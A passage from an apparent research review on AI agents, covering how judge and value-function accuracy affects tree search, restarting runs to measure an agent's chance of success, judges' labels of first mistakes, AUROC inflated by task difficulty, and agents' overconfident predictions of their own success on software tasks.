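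The formula is a strong reason to improve the judge before widening the search, since the limit on candidates grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. But it is too strict as a guide to when search does harm. With Δ and σ both at 0.2, the limit is only two candidates, yet choosing the top score among five still picks the better sibling 49% of the time. The limit is the point where the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average, and choosing the top score can still beat a random choice well beyond it. The losses with perplexity therefore suggest that perplexity's errors favoured wrong answers, as in the example of the bundle offer.

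*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both what a score measures and how search uses it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. One trained judge estimated whether each step was correct, and another estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which is the value of the partial solution.

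| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 47.9% | 56.0% |
| Majority vote over 25 answers | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Beam search on value | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Sampling guided by both scores, then a vote | 63.1% | 70.3% |

Beam search guided by step-correctness scores did worse than a single answer, although it generated 34 times as much text. It did help on MATH, whose competition problems are like those the judge was trained on. Much of the harm therefore came from using the judge on unfamiliar subjects. On science questions, the search became less accurate once it kept three or more partial solutions. Beam search guided by value scores worked much better, partly because a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer, as when it only restates the problem.

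Fadeeva and colleagues' own method samples a next step from the model and accepts it with a probability that rises with the score, so it doesn't always take the highest-scoring step. To test its robustness, they added random noise to the scores on 300 questions from three of the benchmarks, converting each probability to log odds before adding the noise and back afterward. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would typically move a score of 0.70 to somewhere between 0.46 and 0.86. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. On science questions, beam search lost considerably more accuracy than the sampling method, which stayed fairly stable.

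These models are small and answer in text, so the results may not carry over to agents that use current models and learn from the outcomes of their actions. The results do show that the damage from a wrong score depends on how strictly the search follows it.

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment that changed only the search procedure. It first used Monte Carlo tree search with an older model, Llama2-7B, and a trained value function on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when the budget rose from about 7,000 tokens per problem to about 17,000, and most of the search's visits had gone to a few actions. The paper's alternative was sequential halving, which tries all candidate actions equally, drops the worse half and repeats. Combined with a different way of sampling actions, it raised accuracy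 to 58.4% at the larger budget with the same value function.

### Early tests of how accurate scores must be

In 2024 Koh and colleagues compared several judges in the same search, on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena with a GPT-4o agent:

| Source of the scores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker open model | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20 replies averaged | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check for success | 43.5% |

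Even the weak judge helped, and the stronger judge helped more. The last row is not an upper limit for value functions, because the benchmark's check gives 1 to a finished task and 0 to everything else. It identifies success perfectly but gives promising and hopeless unfinished states the same score. A value function that also distinguished between those states might score higher.

Search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% across all 910 tasks, with agents limited to five actions. Without search, the same kind of GPT-4o agent reached only 19.8% even when allowed 30 actions, so search helped this agent more than extra steps did. Search also raised success from 7.6% to 16.7% for a weaker agent, Llama-3-70B, and from 15.0% to 19.2% for GPT-4o on the WebArena benchmark.

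A simpler way to use a judge is re-ranking, where the agent completes several runs and the judge picks one. In Koh and colleagues' test, re-ranking levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, compared with 32.0% for a small search over five states and 37.0% for one over 20. On a real shopping site, an agent that completes five runs may also place five orders. Tree search can stop before placing an order, but it can't safely try the order button as one of several branches.

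Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Their agent wrote database queries and short programs for mathematics problems. To control the judge's accuracy, they simulated a judge that returned each result's true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. When results are either entirely right or entirely wrong and ties count as half, the judge's AUROC equals τ.

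When the judge's accuracy was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. The selection effect helps explain why it needed such an accurate judge. This tree search completed each partial solution in several ways and gave the partial solution the highest score among its completions. If five completions are all wrong, a judge with 80% accuracy will mark at least one as right 67% of the time. At 90% accuracy, this still happens 41% of the time.

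Real judges of that period did no better. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged programs for one set of database questions with 90.0% accuracy after Chen and colleagues showed it the results of running each query. But with this judge, tree search solved 66.0% of the questions, while re-ranking solved 67.0% and was at least 10 to 20 times faster. In 17 of 28 cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search with the strongest judge failed, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search rarely explored anything else.

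The 90% figure applies to one search method, and to simulated errors that score a completely wrong answer as perfect. A judge that gives 0.5 to a state worth 0.4 does far less harm. The figure also can't be a general minimum, because Koh and colleagues' search improved with judges as weak as LLaVA. However, they didn't measure how accurately those judges ranked states.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the benefit of guiding search with scores can depend on the size of the search. They compared how often each method produced at least one correct answer. On the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, beam search with a trained value function beat independent attempts by 7.0 points when each method produced one answer, but trailed by 23.9 points when each produced 32. In 77% to 89% of the search's failures across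 their tests, the value function at some step discarded every workable partial solution available. Independent attempts avoid this error because nothing discards them early. However, the comparison leaves out the difficulty of picking a correct answer from the 32.

### Search with more recent agents

Agents without tree search have improved so much that the gains from tree search reported in 2024 are a poor guide to its benefit now. Koh and colleagues' table includes AgentOccam, which reached 43.1% on WebArena without tree search, more than twice the 19.2% they achieved with it. Search methods have improved too. *WebOperator* (2025) used GPT-4o, as Koh and colleagues had, and reached 42.7% with a budget of 10 steps and 54.6% with 20.

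In February 2026, Agent Alpha with GPT-5.2 completed 77.29% of OSWorld tasks, above the human rate of about 72%. The best competing system in Tang and colleagues' comparison scored 72.58%. But that system used different models, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2 without search, so it doesn't show how much search contributed.

In a second comparison, both systems used GPT-5-mini. Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and picks one, succeeded on 54.29% of tasks, ten points below Agent Alpha. Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 failed, but the totals imply that it also failed about 20 that Agent S3 solved. This is good evidence that tree search can beat choosing among three finished runs, though Agent Alpha's successful runs took more than three times as long, averaging 1,117 seconds compared with 313 for Agent S3. The two systems also differ in other ways, and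 Agent S3 might have done better with more attempts.

Tests that remove one part of a system show more clearly what search adds. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) tested a system that tries to repair a run by returning to an earlier point in it. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the final success rate was 30.3% when the system compared alternative repairs and 22.7% when it followed a single repair path. Removing a list of common failure patterns from the judge's prompt lowered the rate to 25.8%, which erased more than half of the gain from comparing repairs. In *TreeSeeker* (2026), a web research agent scored 56.3 with its full search and 48.0 without the operations that explore and abandon branches.

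*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates the benefit of having several options from the benefit of scoring them well. In a simulated navigation task, an agent that considered one action at a time succeeded in 39.2% of attempts. The success rate rose to 43.3% with a majority vote among several candidate actions and to 56.1% when a trained value function chose the action, so most of the gain came from the scores.

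The benefit also depends on the task. In *ShannonProver* (2026), agents write cryptographic proofs and can undo their steps. One agent that backtracked was enough for routine lemmas, but additional branches raised the share solved from 67% to 90% for lemmas that required a new idea or a change of strategy. Wei and colleagues likewise report that tree search tends to waste computation on questions with clear answers. To save computation, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) proposes that a web agent vote on its next action and use extra computation only when the votes disagree.

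More attempts help only if something can identify the good ones. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on research, coding, reasoning and tool use. More runs raised the chance that at least one would succeed, but the agents often failed to choose a successful one. Even when a reliable check can score every attempt, taking the best of many independent runs soon brings little further gain. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such checks on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the tasks.

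## Scores compared with the agent's measured chance of success

A search can benefit from scores that predict success poorly, so its success rate is weak evidence of how close the scores are to the true value. A direct test requires measuring that value, which researchers can do by returning an agent to the same point in a run many times and counting how often it succeeds.

### Measuring value by restarting the agent

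To estimate the kettle agent's value after its fifth click, a researcher restores the shop to its state at that moment, gives the agent the record of its five clicks, and lets it continue with 25 actions left. If 14 of 20 such continuations succeed, the estimated value is 0.7. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.1.

Bulut (2026) explains in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that developers have used this estimate in mathematics to produce training data for models that check reasoning. Restarting a written solution is easy because the text so far is the entire state, but an agent's state also includes files, running programs and databases.

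Shen and colleagues rebuilt that state for software agents in October 2026. Their main agent was the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which entered commands through a small program and could take up to 100 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that check each fix. For each recorded run, they started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the agent's commands in order, comparing the output and changed files with the record after every command. They ignored differences in timestamps, temporary file names and similar details, but excluded runs with any other mismatch, because continuing from a different state would have measured the value of a different partial run. Of 94 runs, 70 passed. Most of the others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens.

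Most tasks were unsuitable for the experiment. The agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the runs, but it solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. When the agent never solves a task, its chance of success is close to zero from the start, so a mistake during the run can hardly lower it. Shen and colleagues therefore took failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times, and completed measurements for 47 runs.

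Measuring every step of these runs precisely would have required too many continuations, so Shen and colleagues began with eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth step late in the run. When two neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they tested a step halfway between them and repeated this until they had narrowed the drop to a single step. They then increased the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop, which gave each estimate a standard error of about 0.08. A value curve, the estimated value over the course of a run, took 331 continuations on average. About 55 of these went to testing steps that judges had named as mistakes.

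To check the method, Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement at 30 points with eight new continuations each. The two estimates agreed exactly at 21 points and differed by up to 0.38 at the other nine. Eight continuations are too few to measure a small drop, though they can locate a large one.

The shrinking budget also affects the curve, since a run may lose value only because it has fewer steps left. For ten runs, Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of measurements with the full 100 steps available from every point. In four of them, the largest drop moved more than three steps later. Bulut found a related problem in mathematics, where earlier studies had given every continuation the same small allowance of tokens. Sudden rises in success that looked like breakthroughs often occurred just because the remaining work had become short enough to fit. Bulut compared partial solutions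 with fresh attempts for 178 combinations of problem and model, and found only one in which the partial solution met the criteria for having a value that fresh computation couldn't match.

### Where failed runs lose their value

The value drop at step t is the value before the step minus the value after it:

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In a failed run, the drops minus any recoveries add up to the starting value, because the run ends at 0. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. Their point of no return is the first step where they could be 95% confident that the value was at most 0.15 at that step and at every later point they measured. The name is somewhat too strong, since an agent past this point may still have a small chance of success.

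The paper counts a failure as sudden (a "cliff") if a single drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and as gradual ("erosion") otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were sudden and 30 were gradual.

One run failed suddenly while the agent was trying to fix a figure-spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After five steps, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step six the agent ran a search command that was harmless in itself, but it ran it because it had decided that the fault lay in a different part of the code. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. A run on SymPy, an algebra library, failed gradually. Six of eight continuations from step five succeeded, and the chance of success dwindled over the next twenty steps as the agent pursued a wrong explanation. The point of no return came at step 28, six steps before the agent applied its fix.

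The decisive step typically came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Decisive steps differed little from other steps in the type of action, since 81% of them only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. In the runs that Shen and colleagues examined closely, the agent usually went wrong by adopting a mistaken diagnosis.

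The exact decisive step is hard to locate even with hundreds of continuations. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves whose largest drop they knew, it found the right step in only 28% of simulations and came within three steps in 47%. In a gradual failure, several drops may be nearly the same size, and random error can change which one looks largest. The point of no return is more reliable because it depends on repeated failures from a point rather than on comparing small differences.

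The definition of value also affects whether a decisive step exists. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for the first action after which even a correct sequence of actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, as did 7.6% of a set of failures on SWE-bench Verified. In the other τ-bench failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. By contrast, all 47 failures studied by Shen and colleagues had a point of no return, because their measure depends on what the same agent would do next, even if a better agent could still finish the task.

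Human or machine labels can hide this distinction. When no action has made the goal unreachable, Naagarajan and Streif's labels mark the step where the agent gave up. On three of their τ-bench test sets, always choosing the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of runs.

### What judges mark as the first mistake

Shen and colleagues mixed the 47 failed runs with ten successful ones, gave the complete runs to four OpenAI models, and asked each model to name the earliest mistake or answer that there was none. The prompt, taken from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), defines a mistake as a decision that is wrong on the evidence available at the time, takes the task in a wrong direction, and contributes to failure.

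| Judge | "No mistake" in 47 failed runs | Mistake marked in 10 successful runs | Labels in failed runs with no measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 8 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 4 | 21 of 36 |
| o3 | 13 | 3 | 26 of 34 |

At about two thirds of the steps that the judges labelled as mistakes in failed runs, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers on these runs named the decisive step. Another 67 named an earlier step, 88 named a later one, and 26 were "no mistake". Of the 88 late answers, 43 named a step after the point of no return. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chances collapsed at step 6, but three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth, o3, chose a passing test at step 49.

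Measurement error explains some of the mismatch. If the procedure finds the true decisive step only 28% of the time, a perfect judge would match its result in roughly 53 of 188 answers, still far more than the seven observed. The finding of no drop is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step. With that few, a real drop from 0.4 to 0.3 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. Some labels may therefore mark small losses, but only 9 of the 162 coincided with a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

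The labels did carry some information. The step a GPT-6 judge labeled and the steps directly before and after it accounted for 16% of the run's total loss, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

A human software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled a subset of the runs. The engineer marked a mistake in one of the ten successful runs and Claude marked none, so both were much less prone to false alarms than the GPT-6 judges. But the measured chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the engineer had marked as mistakes, or at 9 of the 12 that Claude had marked.

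A judge can be right about a mistake even when the value doesn't drop. The value before a step already reflects the mistakes the agent usually makes there. If the kettle agent almost always forgets to check the delivery date, forgetting it once more hardly changes its chances. The value also reflects the agent's chance of recovering from a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents still solved 72% of tasks after a first mistake. Across the types of task they studied, about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

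Identifying the first mistake in a run is a different task from estimating the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues did not ask their judges for this probability, and a model that marks the wrong step might still estimate it reasonably well. Their results are mainly evidence against treating a marked mistake as a sign that the agent's chance of success has fallen sharply.

### Restarting at the right moment

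Shen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the agent abandoned its run at a chosen step and began again with the steps left. They defined the restart point as the first step at which a fresh attempt was at least 0.10 more likely to succeed than continuing. The calculation used the measured curves and the success rates of the original runs:

| When the agent restarts | Expected success, all runs | Expected success, failed runs only |
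|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 | 0 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| At o3's label | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at any judge's label lowered it. The older judges' labels lowered it partly because they came late. Restarts based on o3's labels happened after 44 steps on average, when little budget was left for a fresh attempt.

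The two newer judges lost for a different reason, which is that they restarted most of the successful runs. On failed runs alone, restarting at their labels did slightly better than restarting at the measured point. The measured curves had an advantage because Shen and colleagues built them only for failed runs and assumed that a policy based on value would never restart a run that was going to succeed. A policy using a real value function would sometimes restart one. The comparison shows how much false alarms worsened the judges' results, but it probably overstates the gain from measuring value.

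Shen and colleagues then ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with the 45% Shen and colleagues had predicted and a measured 26% chance from continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step zero, before the agent had done anything. Continuing and restarting are the same there, so any measured difference is noise. The later restart points provide better evidence. Ten of them came from runs on Django and Matplotlib tasks, and 37 of the 80 restarts from those points (46%) succeeded, compared with an average of about 23% for continuing.

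Running hundreds of continuations to decide on one restart takes too much compute to be practical. The curves are useful as a standard for testing estimates that need less compute, such as a judge's score.

Most of the findings held for a second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in only 34% of its runs. In 60 of its failures, 63% of the labelled steps showed no drop in value, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. Both GPT-6 judges marked mistakes in all ten successful runs. The gain from restarting at the measured point was smaller, at 0.05, because a fresh attempt by a weak agent is less likely to succeed. Both agents belong to the Qwen family and worked on the same benchmark through the same program, and all four main judges came from one company. The size of these effects could be quite different with other agents, benchmarks, programs or judges.

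### Judges that propose a repair

Judges look better when they can say what the agent should have done. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in a simulated back office, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. They gave a judge a run, told it that the run had failed, and asked it to name one step and a replacement action for that step. Canale and Soulis then restored the state before the step and let the original agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its original action. The judge's score was the difference between the two success rates. For example, four successes with the replacement and one with the original gave a score of 60 percentage points.

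All 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested made useful repairs. Across 62 failures, average scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable. As a check, they replayed the agent's own action at random steps, and these replays scored close to zero.

These results are compatible with the poor labels in Shen and colleagues' study, because a repair can help at a step where the value didn't drop. For example, if an agent consistently overlooks a memo that changes the refund rules, opening the memo could raise the agent's chances at almost any earlier point, even though no single step had lowered them. Choosing a good place to intervene is also different from agreeing with other models about where the run went wrong. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models' choice of step but came eighth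 in repairs.

In a second test, a judge watched each run live, without knowing the outcome. It could replace one irreversible action per run before the agent took it. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of 25 successful ones. In Shen and colleagues' study, the same model had marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate evidently depends on the task and the question it is asked. Its live repairs were worth 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 for repairs made after the run had ended. The judge often intervened too early by making the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later.

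This was an easier test of forecasting than most because Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose outcome, success or failure, the agent would nearly always repeat. The judge therefore seldom scored a run with an intermediate value. The successes also came mostly from a stronger agent than the failures, although a follow-up check found no sign that the judges exploited this. Differences between tasks cause a more serious problem in ordinary collections of runs.

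### How task difficulty inflates AUROC

A scorer can appear to predict a run's outcome without using any information from the run. Take the two Django tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used as an example in October 2026. The agent solved the easy task in nine of ten attempts and the hard one in one of ten, and these rates are the scorer's only input.

The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

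| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Wrong |

Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900. Every pair within either task is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500. Bulut derives the general rule that any score depending only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 between attempts at the same question by the same model.

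The figure that most studies report is pooled AUROC, which mixes both kinds of pair:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same agent. It is 18% in the Django example, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. If an agent attempted 500 tasks ten times each, with the same success rate on all of them, w would be 0.2%. In a real dataset of that size it was 0.07%, because tasks that the agent always solved or always failed contribute no same-task pairs.

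More than 99.93% of the pairs in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' coding and general agent datasets compared different tasks or different agents. The rest compared runs of the same task by the same agent. If a scorer went from chance to perfect on those remaining pairs and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. Benchmarks with only one attempt per task have no same-task pairs, so their pooled AUROC can't show whether a scorer recognizes a failing run.

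Bulut demonstrated the effect by reconstructing a published method that uses a model's internal state after four tokens to predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem. The predictor's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the outcomes of earlier runs, using features such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A turn is one exchange between the agent and its environment.

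| Information available | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| The task's failure rate, but nothing about the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Scores that ignore the run do far better on the pooled figure than scores based on reading it. Within tasks, the signal is weak but grows as the run goes on. Some of this growth could come from short runs dropping out of the later rows, but within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

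Results were worse for a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 67,000 of its runs, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns. In another dataset with 17 agents, the failures of more capable agents were generally harder to predict. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues summarize the within-task AUROC of all the early predictors they tested as 0.50 to 0.55.

They did not test prompted judges, which might notice a wrong diagnosis that word counts and error messages miss. But a judge that reads the run can still score it poorly. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, whether finished customer-service runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Even when they ranked runs by the probability it gave to that verdict, the pooled AUROC was 0.433, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

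Low early figures don't necessarily mean that a scorer is bad. Suppose that after five steps, half of the runs on a task have a value of 0.6 and the other half have a value of 0.4. A perfect value function would give every run its exact value, but many of the 0.6 runs would still fail and many of the 0.4 runs would succeed. Its within-task AUROC would be:

0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60

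The first term counts pairs in which the success had the higher value, and the second counts ties. In this simple case, the AUROC equals the higher of the two values. An AUROC of 0.84 would therefore require half of the runs to have a value of 0.84 and the rest 0.16. Shen and colleagues' curves suggest that software runs seldom differ this much so early, since only 4 of their 47 failures had a decisive step within the first five steps. Early AUROC thus depends on both the scorer's skill and how much of the outcome is already settled.

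### The accuracy that stopping and search require

Stopping a run early saves the tokens needed to finish it, but it wastes the work already done and sometimes discards a success. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks each policy solved. They compared stopping rules with a policy that used another agent's results to decide which tasks to attempt. On one set of 500 tasks, that policy solved 162 with two million tokens, whereas attempting the tasks in order solved 53.

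Adding a real predictor that could stop runs after five turns did not improve results. In tests with a different agent on half of the same 500 tasks, it lowered the average number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though every confidence interval included zero. In simulations of predictors with chosen levels of accuracy, stopping after five turns began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. When the simulated errors fell mostly on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00.

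The threshold is so high partly because the stopping rule had to improve on a policy that already favoured easy tasks. With a small budget, that policy uses most of its tokens on runs that are likely to succeed, which leaves few failures to cut short. On another dataset, even perfect discrimination between runs gave no benefit at budgets of two to ten million tokens. These thresholds come from replays of recorded runs and would change with the number of tokens a run uses, the stopping time and the mix of tasks. The calculation would also be different for an operator with only one task, who can't switch to an easier one.

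Tree search depends even more directly on how well a scorer ranks partial runs of the same task, because those are the only runs it compares. Pooled AUROC mostly compares runs from different tasks. A scorer based only on task difficulty could have a pooled AUROC of 0.945, yet it would give all of the kettle agent's next clicks the same score, and the search would choose among them at random.

Within-task AUROC is only an approximate guide to search because it compares separate attempts at a task, which may differ from the first step onward, while search compares sibling states, which differ by a single action. One action usually changes the value little. A failed run that starts at a value of 0.5 and lasts 75 steps loses less than 0.01 per step on average. If a judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and two siblings differ in value by 0.01, the judge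 will prefer the better one only 51% of the time, though a wrong choice loses little.

The choice matters much more at a step like the one in the Matplotlib run where the value fell from 0.28 to zero. With the same random errors, the judge would prefer a sibling with a value of 0.28 to one with a value of zero about 84% of the time. But a real judge may make a systematic error there, because the action that caused the drop was an ordinary search command. Even after seeing the complete run, three of the four judges placed the first mistake eleven steps later.

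## How well agents predict their own success

In February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate the chance that their own runs would succeed, before, during and after each run. The models were far too optimistic, and their estimates did little to separate successes from failures.

### Predicted and actual success on software tasks

GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code's history but couldn't run or change anything. Before the run it saw only the task and the code. During the run it saw what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch.

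| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the run | Predicted from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 0.3.

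Using each model's overall success rate as the prediction for all 100 tasks would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates. The Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from the models' own estimates, before or after the run, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Seeing the patch didn't help the models rank their attempts. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the run to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. The decline appears in all three models but could be chance, because there were so few successes that the 95% confidence intervals are wide (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in the browser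 qutebrowser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success before the run because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another program. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

The test also favours estimates made before the run. Each model attempted each task once, so it can get a high AUROC just by judging each task's difficulty well.

### Falling confidence during the run

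Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps:

| Model | Mean estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. This brought the estimates closer to the low success rates, but confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within 0.05. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in its successes (by 0.46) than in its failures (by 0.38). Gemini's later AUROC of 0.64 seems to be an exception, but it is based on 22 successes and has a standard error of about 0.07.

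The averages alone show that these estimates don't behave like values. A correct value rises in some runs and falls in others, but its average over all runs equals the success rate at every stage. Claude's average estimate should therefore have stayed at 0.27, its success rate, but it fell from 0.64 before the run to 0.17 near the end, then rose to 0.61 when the estimating agent saw the finished patch. Differences between the prompts probably caused these changes. The mid-run prompt asked about signs of confusion, which most long runs contain, while a finished patch shows none of the false starts behind it.

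### Asking the model to find bugs

In one version of the post-run test, the prompt told the estimating agent that its job was to find problems. The agent had to explore the code and report any edge cases or gaps before giving a probability. On one task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had traced the new field through the program, found that a later function would drop it from the output, and given the patch a 25% chance.

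Average estimates dropped to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, which were still well above the actual success rates. As the opening section explained, GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, which improved its calibration but not its ranking. The results for the other two models were more promising:

| Model | Drop for good patches | Drop for bad patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
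|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Rescaling GPT's scores with a standard formula fitted to known outcomes cut its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The prompt lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which would help distinguish the two, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). A bug-finding review also cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. Since rescaling is cheaper, the prompt is worth its price only if a larger test confirms that it helps distinguish good patches from bad ones.

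### Outcome, progress and stage

Three later studies tested forecasts of the outcome, reports of progress, and reports of the stage a task has reached. These are different quantities, which explains some of the studies' apparent disagreements.

In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models answer 646 hard questions with a search engine, eight times each, and state with every tool call how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that they would succeed. The average AUROC of this confidence was about 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 after 90% of it, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Token probabilities predicted success less accurately, and combining several signals didn't help. The models were also overconfident. Halfway through, they gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

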